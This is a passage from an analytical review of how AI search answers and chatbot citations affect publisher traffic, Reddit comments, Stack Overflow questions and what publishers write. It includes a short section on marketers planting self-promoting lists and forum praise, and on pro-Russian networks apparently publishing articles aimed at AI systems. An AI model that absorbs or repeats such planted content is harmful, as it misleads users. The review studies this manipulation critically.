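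Judging by the German result, an outlet that blocks an assistant while its rivals do not may lose readers to them.

None of these studies measured whether newspapers changed the quality of their reporting. In theory, an aggregator could raise or lower quality, since it can bring a newspaper more readers or take them away by being a good enough substitute. A Smith School of Business summary of Calzada and Gil's work describes the effect on quality as a question for future research. The Spanish results suggest that small outlets and hard news had the most income to lose, but they are not evidence that anyone published less hard news.

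### What carries over to assistants

Publishers responded faster when the change was easier to make. Newspapers adjusted their Facebook headlines within three weeks, while Demand Media took months to change what it commissioned. Publishers will therefore probably adapt their wording and format to an assistant long before they change how much testing or reporting they do. Adapting to search is now a permanent job in some newsrooms. CJR's *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (2026) describes editors who study Google's changes and adjust headlines and page descriptions to fit them.

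These earlier changes also mattered to publishers because search engines and feeds sent them visits. A citation from an assistant may bring no visits, but a manufacturer still gains from being named. Companies that sell goods or services could therefore respond more strongly to assistants than publishers that sell only information.

The studies of news aggregators apply least well to AI assistants. Most readers who see only a headline and a short extract still have a reason to open the article. The finding that Google News increased visits overall may therefore not hold for an assistant or a Google AI Overview, which also answers the reader's question.

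Facebook and Google also announced the main changes discussed here, and often explained what they wanted. When Google said it would favour original research, a publisher could try to produce some. ChatGPT's citations can shift without any announcement. Publishers then have to infer the new policy from the pages it cites, which makes them more likely to copy superficial features, as the students did in the ranking contests. Without a known date, researchers also can't easily compare what publishers wrote before and after a change.

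## Natural experiments on AI answers and online writing

Google launched AI Overviews for US users in May 2024, extended them to six more countries that August and brought them to the European Union in early 2025. Google's rules exclude adult material from AI Overviews. Researchers can therefore compare affected publishers with similar publishers that were unaffected or not yet affected.

Most of these studies use difference-in-differences. Researchers measure how much an outcome changed in a group that an event affected, then subtract the change over the same period in a group that it didn't affect. This removes anything that changed both groups equally, such as a quiet summer. The difference is the effect of the event if the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel. Researchers can check whether the groups changed in parallel before the event, but have to assume that they would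 have continued to.

AI answers could affect how many people read a site, how many take part in its discussions and what its authors write. The evidence is strongest for the effect on readership and weakest for the effect on what authors write.

### Effects on reading: clicks from Google

The best evidence on clicks comes from a randomized experiment, which doesn't rely on an assumption of parallel trends because people are assigned to groups by chance. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 US desktop Chrome users to install a browser extension for two weeks. For 374 of them, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google's ordinary page. More than 95% of people in these two groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

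| | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per search, where Google had an overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches without a click, where Google had an overview | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks per search, where Google had no overview | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The table counts only clicks on unpaid links to other sites. AI Overviews cut these clicks by 38% on searches where they appeared, a figure Agarwal and Sen later revised to 39.8%. Where Google had no overview to show, the groups clicked about equally often, as expected if the extension changed nothing else. Overviews came up on about 42% of searches, so the fall across all searches was about 15%. People didn't search more often, so extra searches didn't make up for the lost clicks. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026) cites a second randomized experiment, by Wang and colleagues, that also found a fall of about 40% where overviews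 appeared.

Citations inside the overviews did little to replace the lost visits, accounting for about 8% of all clicks in Agarwal and Sen's data. In a panel of 900 US adults, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people clicked a cited source on about 1% of their visits to pages with an overview. Agarwal and Sen also found that the remaining clicks were no more valuable to publishers, judging by how long people stayed on a site and how often they left immediately. Google had said its overviews send sites better visits.

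Nearly all of the effect came from overviews at the top of the page, where people clicked 0.32 times per search with the overview and 0.60 times without it. Overviews lower down made no difference. However, Google chooses the position and may put overviews at the top for questions that are easy to answer in a paragraph, so moving an overview down might not restore the clicks.

The experiment covers two weeks of desktop searches by paid volunteers, so it leaves out phones and any habits that take longer to form. Agarwal and Sen also sent a third group to AI Mode, Google's conversational version of search. Those who stayed in that group clicked on publishers' sites much less, but so many people dropped out or got around the extension that those who stayed may not be typical.

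### Effects on reading: visits to Wikipedia

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) estimates how much traffic Wikipedia lost to AI search summaries. It compares traffic to English articles with traffic to the German and French versions of the same articles from December 2023 to December 2024. Many readers of English Wikipedia are in the United States, which had AI Overviews from May 2024. Most readers of the German and French editions are in countries that didn't have them until 2025.

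| Compared with | Monthly search visits per English article, before and after | Monthly search visits per article in the other language, before and after | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 4,222 to 3,559 | 624 to 557 | −5.5% |
| French | 4,305 to 3,625 | 578 to 511 | −4.8% |
| Japanese, to July 2024 | 5,836 to 4,947 | 926 to 941 | −16.5% |

English articles have far more readers, so Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan compare percentage changes in visits rather than changes in the number of visits. In the German comparison, search visits fell to 84.3% of their earlier level for English articles and 89.2% for German ones. Dividing the English figure by the German one gives 94.5%, an estimated loss of about 5.5%. A simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated the effect of AI Overviews at almost 16%, because most of that fall also occurred on German Wikipedia.

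Peyronnet and Zhang and colleagues cite a loss of about 15%, which comes from an earlier version of this study. The current version relies on the German and French comparisons, which give a loss of about 5%. It keeps the Japanese comparison only as supporting evidence, because that edition's readers differ more from English readers and the comparison covers just three months after the launch. The Japanese estimate is much larger, so the result depends strongly on the choice of language.

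Even a 5% loss is about 100 million search visits a month. The 5% figure probably understates the effect on readers who saw an overview, since only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States and Google showed overviews for only some searches. Wikipedia had a net loss even though it is among the sources that AI summaries cite most often.

The German and French comparisons agree closely, but the languages' trends were not perfectly parallel before May 2024. The estimated loss would stop being statistically significant if month-to-month differences in trend unrelated to AI could, after the launch, exceed 40% of the largest difference before it for German, or 35% for French. The data also end in December 2024, when AI Overviews were less common than they are now.

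### Effects on reading: visits after blocking AI crawlers

News publishers began to block AI companies' crawlers in mid-2023. Zhao and Berman followed 30 large news sites, including CNN and the New York Times, and found that about 75% blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point. Because the sites blocked AI crawlers at different times, Zhao and Berman could compare sites that had blocked them with sites that hadn't yet or never did. They estimated that blocking led to a 7% loss in visits, which appeared within six weeks.

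Some of the lost visits might have been the crawlers themselves. To check this, Zhao and Berman used a panel that records the browsing of US households. It showed a fall of about the same size, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. The effect was no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks, and news sites ranked 101 to 500 by traffic showed no sign of a loss, so the result may apply only to the most visited publishers, and perhaps only briefly.

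It is also unclear why blocking would reduce a newspaper's readership so soon. Because chatbots sent publishers few visits before May 2024, Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots mentioned blocked newspapers less often, so fewer people thought to visit them. But blocking doesn't remove information about a newspaper from a model that has already been trained. The explanation is more plausible for assistants that were already fetching pages as they answered. A study by Lin (2026), which Liu describes, supports this distinction. News sites fell in traffic rankings after blocking OpenAI's search crawler, but not after blocking the crawler that collects training data.

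### Why few sites left AI Overviews

Google made its opt-out from AI features available to every site on 31 August 2026. In Peyronnet's erosion model, the best publishers leave sooner when leaving is easier, but Liu looked for departures in the eleven weeks after the opt-out opened to all sites and found almost none.

Only a site's owner can see whether it has opted out, so Liu looked for sites that still ranked in Google's top ten but that AI Overviews no longer cited. The study covers about 22,000 sites that already blocked AI crawlers, which presumably had the most reason to opt out, and 180,000 that didn't. After a week, AI Overviews were still citing more than 99.5% of the blocking sites with enough citations to check. By mid-November, the share of sites without citations hadn't risen in either group.

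Liu also compared how often AI Overviews cited the same site for the same search before and after the change. Sites that had refused to let Google train its Gemini models on their pages gained 1.1 percentage points relative to sites that blocked nothing, from a starting rate of 43%. They had already been gaining slightly before August, so the opt-out probably didn't cause the increase. But their rate would have fallen if many of them had opted out.

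Zyppy, a search consultancy, is the only site publicly confirmed to have opted out, and its case shows the kind of change Liu was looking for. Zyppy had been a source in 6 of the 10 overviews on pages where it ranked in the top ten. While it was opted out, it appeared in none of 7 overviews.

A site that leaves still loses readers to the overview, and its link there goes to a competitor. This could explain why so few left, though Liu can't separate it from other reasons, such as waiting to see what rivals do. Many of the sites that block AI may also not feel strongly about it, since nearly two thirds of those that refused Gemini training used a one-click setting from the internet company Cloudflare. Eleven weeks is too short to tell whether publishers will use the option later, or threaten to leave in order to negotiate payment.

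### Effects on taking part: comments on Reddit

Reddit gained from AI Overviews, at least for a while. The site consists of communities where people write posts and others comment on them. Google's regular search results can list adult communities, but its AI Overviews are not allowed to cite them. Zhang and colleagues used this rule to compare 70,683 ordinary communities with 34,329 adult ones before and after the international launch of AI Overviews in August 2024, using data from January 2024 to July 2025.

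Daily comments in ordinary communities rose by 12.0% and the number of people commenting by 12.4%, both relative to adult communities. The similar percentages suggest that more people joined in, rather than that the same people wrote more. Small and medium-sized communities gained most in proportion to their size. Comments rose by 56% in the second-smallest quarter of communities, compared with 10% in the largest quarter. Zhang and colleagues infer that AI Overviews led people to communities they would otherwise have missed.

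Ordinary communities rose from an average of 105.4 to 114.5 comments a day, while adult communities fell from 32.3 to 28.8. More than a quarter of the estimated gain in comments therefore comes from the decline in adult communities, and including that part is justified only if ordinary communities would have lost as many comments without AI Overviews. This is less of a concern for the number of people commenting, which barely changed in adult communities.

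The results are also fairly sensitive to differences in the groups' trends. If causes unrelated to AI had made the trends diverge after the launch by more than 30% of the largest divergence before it, the gain in comments would no longer be statistically significant. For commenters, the limit is 50%. Reddit had also signed a licensing deal with Google in February 2024, and a Google update the next month raised Reddit's position in ordinary search results. Zhang and colleagues found no jump in comments in the 30 days after either event, but a test that short could miss a slower effect.

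A language model sorted the communities by whether a reader could get most of their value without joining the discussion. Communities about facts gained 7.7 comments a day, while those about opinions, advice and personal experience gained 17.6. Zhang and colleagues argue that readers can get a fact from a summary, whereas a summary of a discussion only draws attention to it. For example, someone who asks about the battery life of a pair of headphones can stop at the overview, while someone who wants to know how they feel after ten hours may go on to read the owners' arguments. The result fits this account, but the gains are absolute numbers of comments, so part of the gap could reflect differences in community size.

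The advantage of communities about experience largely disappeared after Google launched AI Mode worldwide in August 2025. AI Mode lets people ask follow-up questions without leaving Google. These communities' extra gain fell from 9.5 comments a day to about zero, and from 6.3 commenters to 2.6. By November 2025, Zhang and colleagues could no longer detect any difference between ordinary and adult communities relative to July 2024. The timing suggests that AI Mode was the cause, but every ordinary community got it at once, and other things were changing too, including how often ChatGPT cited Reddit.

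Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect on the number of new posts or of people writing them. AI Overviews seem to have brought more people into existing discussions without leading them to start new ones. An assistant can also cite comments, but the researchers counted them without measuring whether they became more useful or more like what Google selects.

### Effects on writing: questions and answers

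The clearest fall in writing came before most assistants cited sources. Zhang and colleagues report that del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) found a 25% drop in questions on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another, within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Programmers had taken their questions elsewhere. They couldn't have been writing to win citations from ChatGPT, because in its basic form it then answered from its training and gave no links to sources.

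The remaining questions were harder. For *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate a sample of 54,600 questions about the programming language Python from 2020 to 2025. Basic questions fell from 33% of the total before ChatGPT to about 7% three years after its release, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. The code in the questions also became more complex.

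These are shares of a shrinking total, so the change doesn't mean that programmers wrote more advanced questions than before. If a forum went from 1,000 questions a week to 250, for example, advanced questions could rise from 15% to 54% of the total while falling from 150 to 135. Han and colleagues also have no comparison group unaffected by ChatGPT, so they rely on the change in trend after its release.

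They argue that easy questions disappeared mainly from topics that Stack Overflow had already covered thoroughly, and on which a model would have had plenty of training data. But the share of basic questions fell by an extra 0.13 percentage points a week for common topics and 0.11 for rare ones. Although only the figure for common topics was statistically significant, the two estimates are too close to establish a difference.

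The evidence on whether Reddit lost questions is mixed. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) examined communities whose questions a model could answer directly, and its estimate rules out a fall in posts of more than 3.4%. The paper also cites a study by Gao and Hahn (2025) that found an 8.3% fall in Reddit advice communities. Neither study found a loss as large as Stack Overflow's. This may be because people visit Reddit for company as well as answers, as Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) propose.

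There is only weak evidence that people wrote less for Wikipedia after ChatGPT's release. According to Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found that popular articles resembling ChatGPT's output lost more readers than other articles did, but the evidence that people also edited them less was weaker. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan did not measure editing in their own study.

The style of some answers has changed as well. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026) tracked words typical of language models across Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow. These words became more common mainly on sites with a lot of code. Part of the increase came from 9,573 people who answered questions regularly both before and after ChatGPT's release, so newcomers weren't the only cause. These people may have used ChatGPT to write their answers or picked up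 its vocabulary. Either would make writing on the web more like an assistant's, even if nobody was trying to be cited.

### Effects on writing: what news sites publish

The most direct evidence on professional publishers comes from Zhao and Berman, who also examined how the 30 news sites changed after ChatGPT's release. They counted the elements in archived copies of the sites' pages and compared the changes with those at the 100 largest retail sites, to account for general changes in web design.

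| Part of the page | Change relative to retail sites | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | +70% | Yes |
| Interactive elements | +68% | Yes |
| Advertising and targeting technology | +50% | Yes |
| Images, video and other media | +41% | No |
| Article elements | −31% | No |

Zhao and Berman interpret this as a move toward material that a language model can't easily reproduce. But the interactive elements are mostly buttons and input fields, so a subscription form would raise the count just as a chart that readers can explore would. The growth in advertising code suggests that publishers redesigned their pages partly to earn more from each visit, which they might have done regardless of AI.

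The finding that news sites didn't publish more text rests partly on Internet Archive data, in which the number of distinct article URLs fell moderately over the years while the number of image URLs grew. These counts depend on what the archive saved, and they don't measure how much reporting went into an article.

Job advertisements for writers, editors and similar roles fell more slowly than those for other staff at the same companies, so their share of the total rose. This is some evidence that publishers were not quickly replacing journalists with AI. But job advertisements don't show how many people left, and a newsroom can shrink while still recruiting.

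Most of Zhao and Berman's data predate AI Overviews, so they can't show whether editors have since changed their articles to suit the assistants that cite them.

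## What assistants cite and how publishers have reacted

Logs of an assistant's answers show which pages it tends to cite, and a sudden change in those citations suggests that its policy for selecting sources has changed. If publishers write for assistants, what they publish should change after the policy does. Researchers and marketing companies have logged millions of citations, but they know much less about how publishers responded.

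### What goes with more citations

The most detailed logs come from Chen and Koudas, who asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the same questions every day from 24 June to 21 September 2026. One collection contains 396,188 citations from 143,249 answers about US home internet, a market with a few large brands. The other contains 71,849 citations from 14,850 answers about proposal software for architecture, engineering and construction firms, a market with many little-known vendors.

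The assistants cited very different kinds of site. In the home internet collection, ChatGPT cited two pages per answer on average, and 64% of its citations went to internet providers' own sites. Gemini cited ten pages per answer, and 83% of its citations went to other sites, including 13% to Reddit. A provider therefore has reason to work on its own pages if it wants ChatGPT to cite them, but it needs other people to write about it if it wants to appear in Gemini's answers.

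Sellers of GEO advice often recommend adding FAQ blocks, summary boxes, author details and structured data (markup that labels the parts of a page for software). Pages with these features got more citations, but the advantage disappeared when Chen and Koudas compared pages on the same website.

| Practice | Difference in citations, all sites | Difference in citations, same site |
|---|---|---|
| FAQ block | +18% | −3% |
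| Summary box | +21% | +7% |
| Author details | +15% | −5% |
| Structured data | +8% | −5% |
| Faster loading | +12% | −1% |

None of the differences in the last column is statistically significant. A useless feature can look useful if heavily cited sites use it more often. Suppose a famous site and an obscure one have ten pages each, and every page gets 20 citations on the famous site and 2 on the obscure one. If eight of the famous site's pages have FAQ blocks and two of the obscure site's do, pages with blocks average 16.4 citations and pages without them average 5.6. In the real data, FAQ blocks appeared on 43% of pages in the most-cited quarter of sites and 23% in the least-cited quarter.

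Only measures of how well a page matched the questions passed all five of Chen and Koudas's statistical tests. When two pages on the same site differed by one standard deviation in how well a paragraph matched, roughly the gap between an average page and one in the top sixth, the better match had 15.5% more citations. The same gap in how well titles matched came with 14.1% more citations, but matching titles made no difference on ChatGPT, which searches with its own wording.

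Even so, all the page features together explained only 2.8% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations among pages of the same site. How often ChatGPT's own search retrieved a page and ranked it near the top explained 32%. Some of that is expected, since ChatGPT cites only what it retrieves, but advice about page design still addresses only a small part of what decides citations. In the software market, the gap was narrower (30% for retrieval and ranking, 10% for page features) and not statistically significant.

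The model's existing knowledge also matters. About 47% of ChatGPT's citations went to sites that its model also named when answering the same question without search. To test the effect of names, Chen and Koudas had the model pick three of five products from equally long descriptions, with and without brand names. Spectrum, an internet provider, made the top three 33 percentage points less often when its name was shown, while Google Fiber made it 12 points more often. Telling the model that the names were random didn't remove the effect. The same description reached the top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another.

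Small vendors can't count on such recognition. In the software market, the odds that ChatGPT named a vendor were about 40 times higher when it cited another site's page that mentioned the vendor, compared with about four times higher for the large internet providers. An unknown company therefore has much more to gain than a well-known one from getting others to mention it, or from writing those mentions itself.

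Chen and Koudas studied small models through developer interfaces (APIs), which may choose sources differently from the products people use. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI's API Only Partly Matched ChatGPT's Citations, Paper Finds* that the API cited the same sites as ChatGPT more often than the same pages. Chen and Koudas's findings about kinds of site are therefore more likely to apply to those products than their findings about individual pages.

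### Google's three ways of choosing sources

In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 11,500 queries through Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash in December 2025. Although Google makes all three, any two of them shared on average only 11 to 18% of their combined sources.

| | Google Search | AI Overviews | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources on the 1,000 most popular sites | 38% | 37% | 28% |
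| Queries whose top source was on one of those sites | 53% | 40% | 33% |
| Sources in common when the same query ran twice | 78% | 66% | 46% |

The two AI systems were more likely than Google Search to use less popular sites, which could help the small headphone laboratory. They were also more likely to use Google's own sites, such as YouTube, and less likely to use government and educational sites.

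A publisher would struggle to learn much from its results in AI Overviews. Trivial edits to a query, such as adding a question mark or writing "U.S." for "United States", reduced the similarity between the two lists of sources AI Overviews cited by 29%, on top of the ordinary variation between runs. The reduction was 14% for Google Search and 4% for Gemini.

Grossman and colleagues also found that 21 popular publishers, including the New York Times, the BBC, Reuters and Consumer Reports, never appeared among Gemini's sources, although Google Search and AI Overviews each retrieved them for at least 20 queries. All 21 block Google-Extended, a crawler setting that lets sites keep their pages from being used to train Gemini or support its answers. Gemini followed this setting, so anyone who asked it about headphones got an answer without Consumer Reports' tests. This resembles the adverse selection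 in Peyronnet's model, in which the best publishers withdraw first.

Google says that the setting doesn't affect AI Overviews. But Grossman and colleagues found that sites that blocked the crawler were significantly less likely to appear in AI Overviews than in Google Search, even after accounting for the sites' popularity and subject. Blocking may not be the cause, because these sites could differ in ways the researchers didn't measure, such as having paywalls. Liu also found that AI Overviews still cited nearly all the blocking sites a year later.

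### Reddit's fall in ChatGPT

ChatGPT's citations shifted several times in 2026. According to seoClarity, which sells search marketing software, they dropped on 8 March and 19 April across five countries and recovered in May. Sistrix, a German competitor, found that 47% of citations in German answers shifted within 48 hours when ChatGPT changed from GPT-5 mini to GPT-5.5 on 23 May.

The best-documented shift affected Reddit in August. The figures come mainly from Promptwatch, a company that tracks assistants' answers for brands, and Search Engine Journal's *Why Reddit’s ChatGPT Citation Drop Isn’t Fully Explained* sets them out in order.

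| Date in 2026 | What Promptwatch recorded in ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| 18 July to 7 August | Reddit averages 3.83% of citations |
| 8 August | Searches limited to a single site jump from 0.37% to 16.8% of background searches, and Reddit's share falls to about 2.5% |
| 14 August | Reddit's share falls below 1% |
| 14 to 17 August | Reddit averages 0.52%, down 86% from July |

Many reports blamed Reddit's loss of citations on the new style of searching. Ray (2026) argues in *What We Can Learn From Evolving ChatGPT Fan-Out Queries* that, to avoid spam, ChatGPT was limiting searches to sites it already trusted. These searches might explain the first drop. But their share then held steady at 16 to 17%, so they don't explain why Reddit lost most of its remaining citations six days later.

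OpenAI may have told the model to avoid Reddit, but nobody has shown that it did. Willison (2026), in *ChatGPT search now uses the site:operator at scale*, links the change of 8 August to a notice two days earlier in which OpenAI promised more reliable facts and more focused answers. Willison looked for a new instruction about Reddit in ChatGPT's hidden prompt and found none, but the leaked copies of that prompt may be out of date.

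Promptwatch said that a fault in its data collection could have exaggerated the fall. A second company's figures make it less likely that such a fault explains all of it. Brandlight's *The August Citation Shift* (2026) compares 9 August with 16 August and reports that Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations fell from 1.94% to 0.21% in three industries. Both dates come after the change in searching, so the comparison captures the second drop separately. However, both companies took their data from ChatGPT's consumer interface, so a change in how it displays links could have distorted both companies' figures.

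Brandlight's share figure also slightly overstates the loss. Reddit's citations fell from 1,408 to 270, or 81%, but its share fell by 89% because ChatGPT was citing more pages overall. Brandlight concludes that only ChatGPT began citing Reddit less, but its evidence for Google is that total citations barely changed, which doesn't show how many went to Reddit. Promptwatch measured this and found falls of 11% in Google's AI Overviews and 31% in its AI Mode, according to Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026).

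An average can hide large differences between questions. *ChatGPT Searches Individual Subreddits By Name* (Mohanadasan, 2026) describes an answer for which ChatGPT searched a single Reddit community, going back ten years, and took six of its eight citations from there. One answer can't show how common this was, but it rules out a complete ban on citing Reddit.

Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations dropped sharply in September 2025, shortly after Google stopped letting outside tools request 100 results at a time. The analyst Kevin Indig suggested that the companies that supply ChatGPT with search results could no longer reach the deeper pages, where Reddit threads often appear. Semrush, which checked 230,000 prompts over 13 weeks, found that Wikipedia's share fell at the same time and that the two sites remained ChatGPT's most cited. If Indig is right, a publisher can lose citations because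 of another company's decision, even if OpenAI's view of the publisher hasn't changed.

### Official sources gain and large publishers lose

*ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows* (Southern, October 2026) reports that government health sites, research sites and regulators rose in ChatGPT's US citation rankings, while sites that explain such material to the public fell. *AI answer engines bypass local news outlets going straight to official sources* (Waugh, 2026) describes a similar pattern in local news, where chatbots often pass over local papers even on council business and crime.

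Reddit's losses can't account for much of this. If everything else had stayed the same, the August drop would have raised every other site's share by only about 3%.

Citing the original source is usually better for a question about a drug's side effects, but the sites that gain are those that need the credit least. A regulator will publish its decisions whether or not anyone links to them, while a local paper that sends a reporter to a council meeting depends on readers. The official minutes also won't include what the council would rather leave out. A policy that favours official sources is harder for marketers to game, but it offers less to publishers who check what officials say.

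Large publishers then lost citations too. Crowe (2026), in *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates*, reported in November that ChatGPT's citations of them had fallen by up to 90%, although their Google rankings were stable. The 90% figure is the worst case, so the typical loss may have been much smaller.

Ray, in *Are Citations in AI Search Affected by Google Organic Visibility Changes?*, suspected that a site's AI citations generally follow its visibility in Google, and examined 11 sites that had suddenly lost that visibility. Even if Ray is right, a site might also lose citations when only the assistant changes and the site's Google rankings stay stable. Its owner would then get no warning from the search data that most publishers watch.

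Large swings seem to be normal. *The 50 Most-Cited Websites in ChatGPT (November 2026)* (Ong, 2026) gives monthly figures from Ahrefs, another seller of search marketing tools. In one month, the second-ranked site lost 32% of its citations but kept its place, a lower-ranked site gained 62%, and another lost 46%. Nine of the fifty sites were new to the list. English Wikipedia ranked first with 10.1% of citations to the top sites, so its share of all citations must be lower.

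### What the trackers leave out

The companies behind these figures sell tracking or marketing services, so they benefit when changes look alarming. Brandlight, for example, advises brands to check their citations every week. The figures may still be accurate, and Promptwatch was open about its doubts, but outsiders can't check most of the underlying data.

The samples are also selective. As Willison points out, Promptwatch's figures cover only the prompts it tracks, and companies that pay to follow their brands probably care more about software and insurance than about poetry or homework. According to Flize, Promptwatch counts only answers that cite at least one source. If ChatGPT stopped searching for half of all questions, Reddit could lose half its citations while its share stayed the same. Southern reported in October that most answers to people using ChatGPT for free without an account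 involved no search.

Tools that track citations by asking one question at a time miss the later replies in a conversation. Profound analysed about 700,000 conversations from late 2025 and found that ChatGPT's first reply was 2.5 times as likely to include citations as its tenth. Citation counts also miss pages that ChatGPT retrieves but doesn't cite, which are about half of all the pages it retrieves, according to Ahrefs' *Why ChatGPT Cites One Page Over Another (Study of 1.4M Prompts)*.

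These gaps matter less for a sudden change than for a gradual one. If the same prompts give very different results a week apart, the assistant or the measurement has changed, even if the prompts aren't typical. But a slow rise in citations of official sources could come from a change in which prompts the company tracks.

### Lists, planted posts and propaganda

Some companies have responded by writing "best of" lists that include their own products. A headphone maker might publish "The 10 Best Headphones for Flying" and rank its own pair first. The page matches a common question and looks like a comparison, so an assistant may cite it as if it were independent.

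Seer Interactive's *The Listicle Window Is Closing in AI Search* reports that lists of all kinds, self-promoting or not, made up 16.6% of two million ChatGPT citations over three and a half months. The agency's headline figure is a 30% fall from December 2025 to January 2026, but much of that seems to reflect a changing mix of prompts. On a constant set of prompts, the share of lists fell only about 10%, from 17.2% to 15.5%, and recovered to 16.7% in the part of February covered.

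Chen and Koudas give a stronger reason to doubt the tactic. When ChatGPT retrieved a list, the odds that it cited the list were about half those for other pages at the same rank. The odds were about a third for comparison pages and Reddit threads. These results don't show whether companies have stopped producing lists. Companies may even produce more to make up for the lower success rate, since a language model can write one in seconds.

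A company can also plant praise on a forum under the name of an ordinary user, and trackers have given brands a reason to try. Promptwatch's *How Did AI Search Engines Use Reddit in January 2026?* said that Reddit marketing should be a core part of a brand's plans for AI, seven months before Promptwatch reported Reddit's collapse. The advice didn't call for disguise, and brands can market honestly on Reddit. But Reddit's communications chief told Axios that brands using the site to "hack" their presence on AI platforms risk frustrating their customers, with no guarantee of results elsewhere.

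After the August drop, Brandlight told brands that citations had moved to LinkedIn and Instagram and that brands could compete for them there. Citations of LinkedIn had risen by 34% in a week across the assistants Brandlight tracks. Steve Rubel, an executive at the public relations firm Burson, told Axios that brands should instead stop chasing whichever source is cited most and publish well-supported information in many places. Marketers are therefore watching citation shifts closely, but Brandlight's advice doesn't prove that any brands moved.

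Propagandists may be writing for assistants too. Pro-Russian networks have published huge numbers of articles on sites that few people visit, and some researchers believe the real audience is AI systems, which might absorb the articles in training or find them in a search. Others doubt that this strategy works well. In some tests, chatbots often repeated the networks' claims, while in others they did so rarely, and mostly on subjects that reliable sites had hardly covered. The questions used probably explain part of the disagreement, because chatbots will repeat more of the networks' false claims when asked about those claims than when asked what people normally ask.

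An accidental case supports the idea that assistants are most vulnerable to unreliable sources where coverage has gaps. Hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, Grossman and colleagues found an AI Overview stating that Paul had won. Only one of its several cited sources, a satirical Facebook post, contained that claim. No reliable page could have reported a result yet. On questions about US politicians, which reliable sites cover thoroughly, 11.4% of the rated sources in AI Overviews had questionable credibility, compared with 10.6% in Google Search and 15.0% in Gemini. The ratings covered only about half the sources, but they don't suggest that unreliable sites dominate AI Overviews.

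### How news publishers responded

News publishers have reacted mainly to lost traffic. DMG Media, owner of the *Daily Mail*, told Britain's competition authority that its click-through rates had fallen by as much as 89% in 2025 (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*). That is a worst case from a company asking a regulator to act, and it is far above the average fall of about 40% that Agarwal and Sen measured in their experiment. Publishers' court challenges to AI Overviews have stalled, while Google is running licensing pilots and payment tests.

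Everything-PR, a public relations trade site, cites a 2026 Reuters Institute survey of 280 media executives in 51 countries, in which the median respondent expected visits from search to fall by 43% over three years. One in five expected a loss of more than 75%. Such forecasts can affect what gets published before traffic falls, for instance if an editor cancels a series of explainers because it no longer looks worth the money. The survey figures don't show how often that has happened.

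A few newsrooms have tested changes and measured the results. Digiday's *How Forbes is using ChatGPT referral data to create audience cohorts* describes how *Forbes* has grouped its readers using data on visitors from ChatGPT. *Forbes* also switched the recommendations on its article pages from related subjects to each reader's interests, and says clicks on them then rose by about 300%. A more personalized home page raised the click rate there by 45%. *Forbes* was trying to get more from each visitor, as were the newspapers that Zhao and Berman found using more advertising technology. Its changes affected which article a reader saw next but did not alter the articles themselves.

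### AI-written pages

The largest visible change in online writing is the growth of AI-generated text. By one estimate, about one in four crawlable web pages contained some in August 2026. Several causes could produce that figure, so it doesn't by itself show that publishers are writing what assistants tend to cite.

The simplest explanation is that AI made writing cheap. A shop with 5,000 products can now get a description of each one for almost nothing, and it would want those descriptions even if assistants didn't exist. Mass-produced pages such as eHow's also earned money from search engines long before ChatGPT. And the rewriting experiments gave no sign that newer models generally favor AI-written prose, so wanting citations is a reason to publish more pages but not to have AI write them.

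The share of open pages containing AI-generated text would also rise if human writers withdrew their work. If 20 of 100 open pages contain AI-generated text and 20 of the other 80 move behind a paywall, the share rises to 25% without any new writing. Assistants may have contributed to such withdrawals, as in the case of RTINGS, by taking visits away rather than by rewarding AI text.

The estimate is also uncertain. Detection software mislabels some human writing as AI-written and misses some AI writing, particularly after a person has edited it. A page with one AI-written paragraph counts the same as a page with no human author, although the two reflect very different ways of working.

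### Whether citation changes altered the writing

The logs reliably show when citations changed in 2026, but the evidence about writing is mostly anecdotes, advice to marketers and a survey of expectations.

Google's updates make it harder to tell from dates alone why a publisher changed what it publishes. Solis found in *Google March Core Update Visibility Shifts & Patterns In the US* that the March 2026 update moved visibility away from aggregators and quick-answer sites and toward institutions, specialists and established brands. ChatGPT's sources moved in a similar direction later that year. A site that stopped publishing short explainers in the summer could have been responding to either change, or to falling income. MediaPost reported that news publishers had also lost traffic after a Google update in December 2025.

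Frequent reversals could mislead publishers as well as researchers. If the headphone site lost half its ChatGPT citations in March, added FAQ blocks to every page in April, and saw its citations return in May, its owner would credit the FAQ blocks. But in seoClarity's data, citations recovered in May across five countries, so they would probably have returned anyway. Some of the advice that Chen and Koudas found useless may have started with coincidences like this. Citation changes would then be affecting what people write without leading them toward anything the assistant is more likely to cite.

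Reddit's drop in citations in August offers the best chance to properly test whether citations affect what people post. Reddit said the drop had "no meaningful impact" on its business because AI assistants send it little of its traffic, so most of its users had no reason to notice, but anyone posting to win citations did. Researchers could count promotional posts before and after 14 August in communities that ChatGPT had cited often and in those it had rarely cited. If promotion fell only in the first group, and rose on LinkedIn among the same brands, that would be good evidence that the change in citations had affected what at least marketers post. An effect on reporters or product testers would be harder to detect because they rarely explain why they dropped a project.

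## Which citation rules hold up when writers adapt

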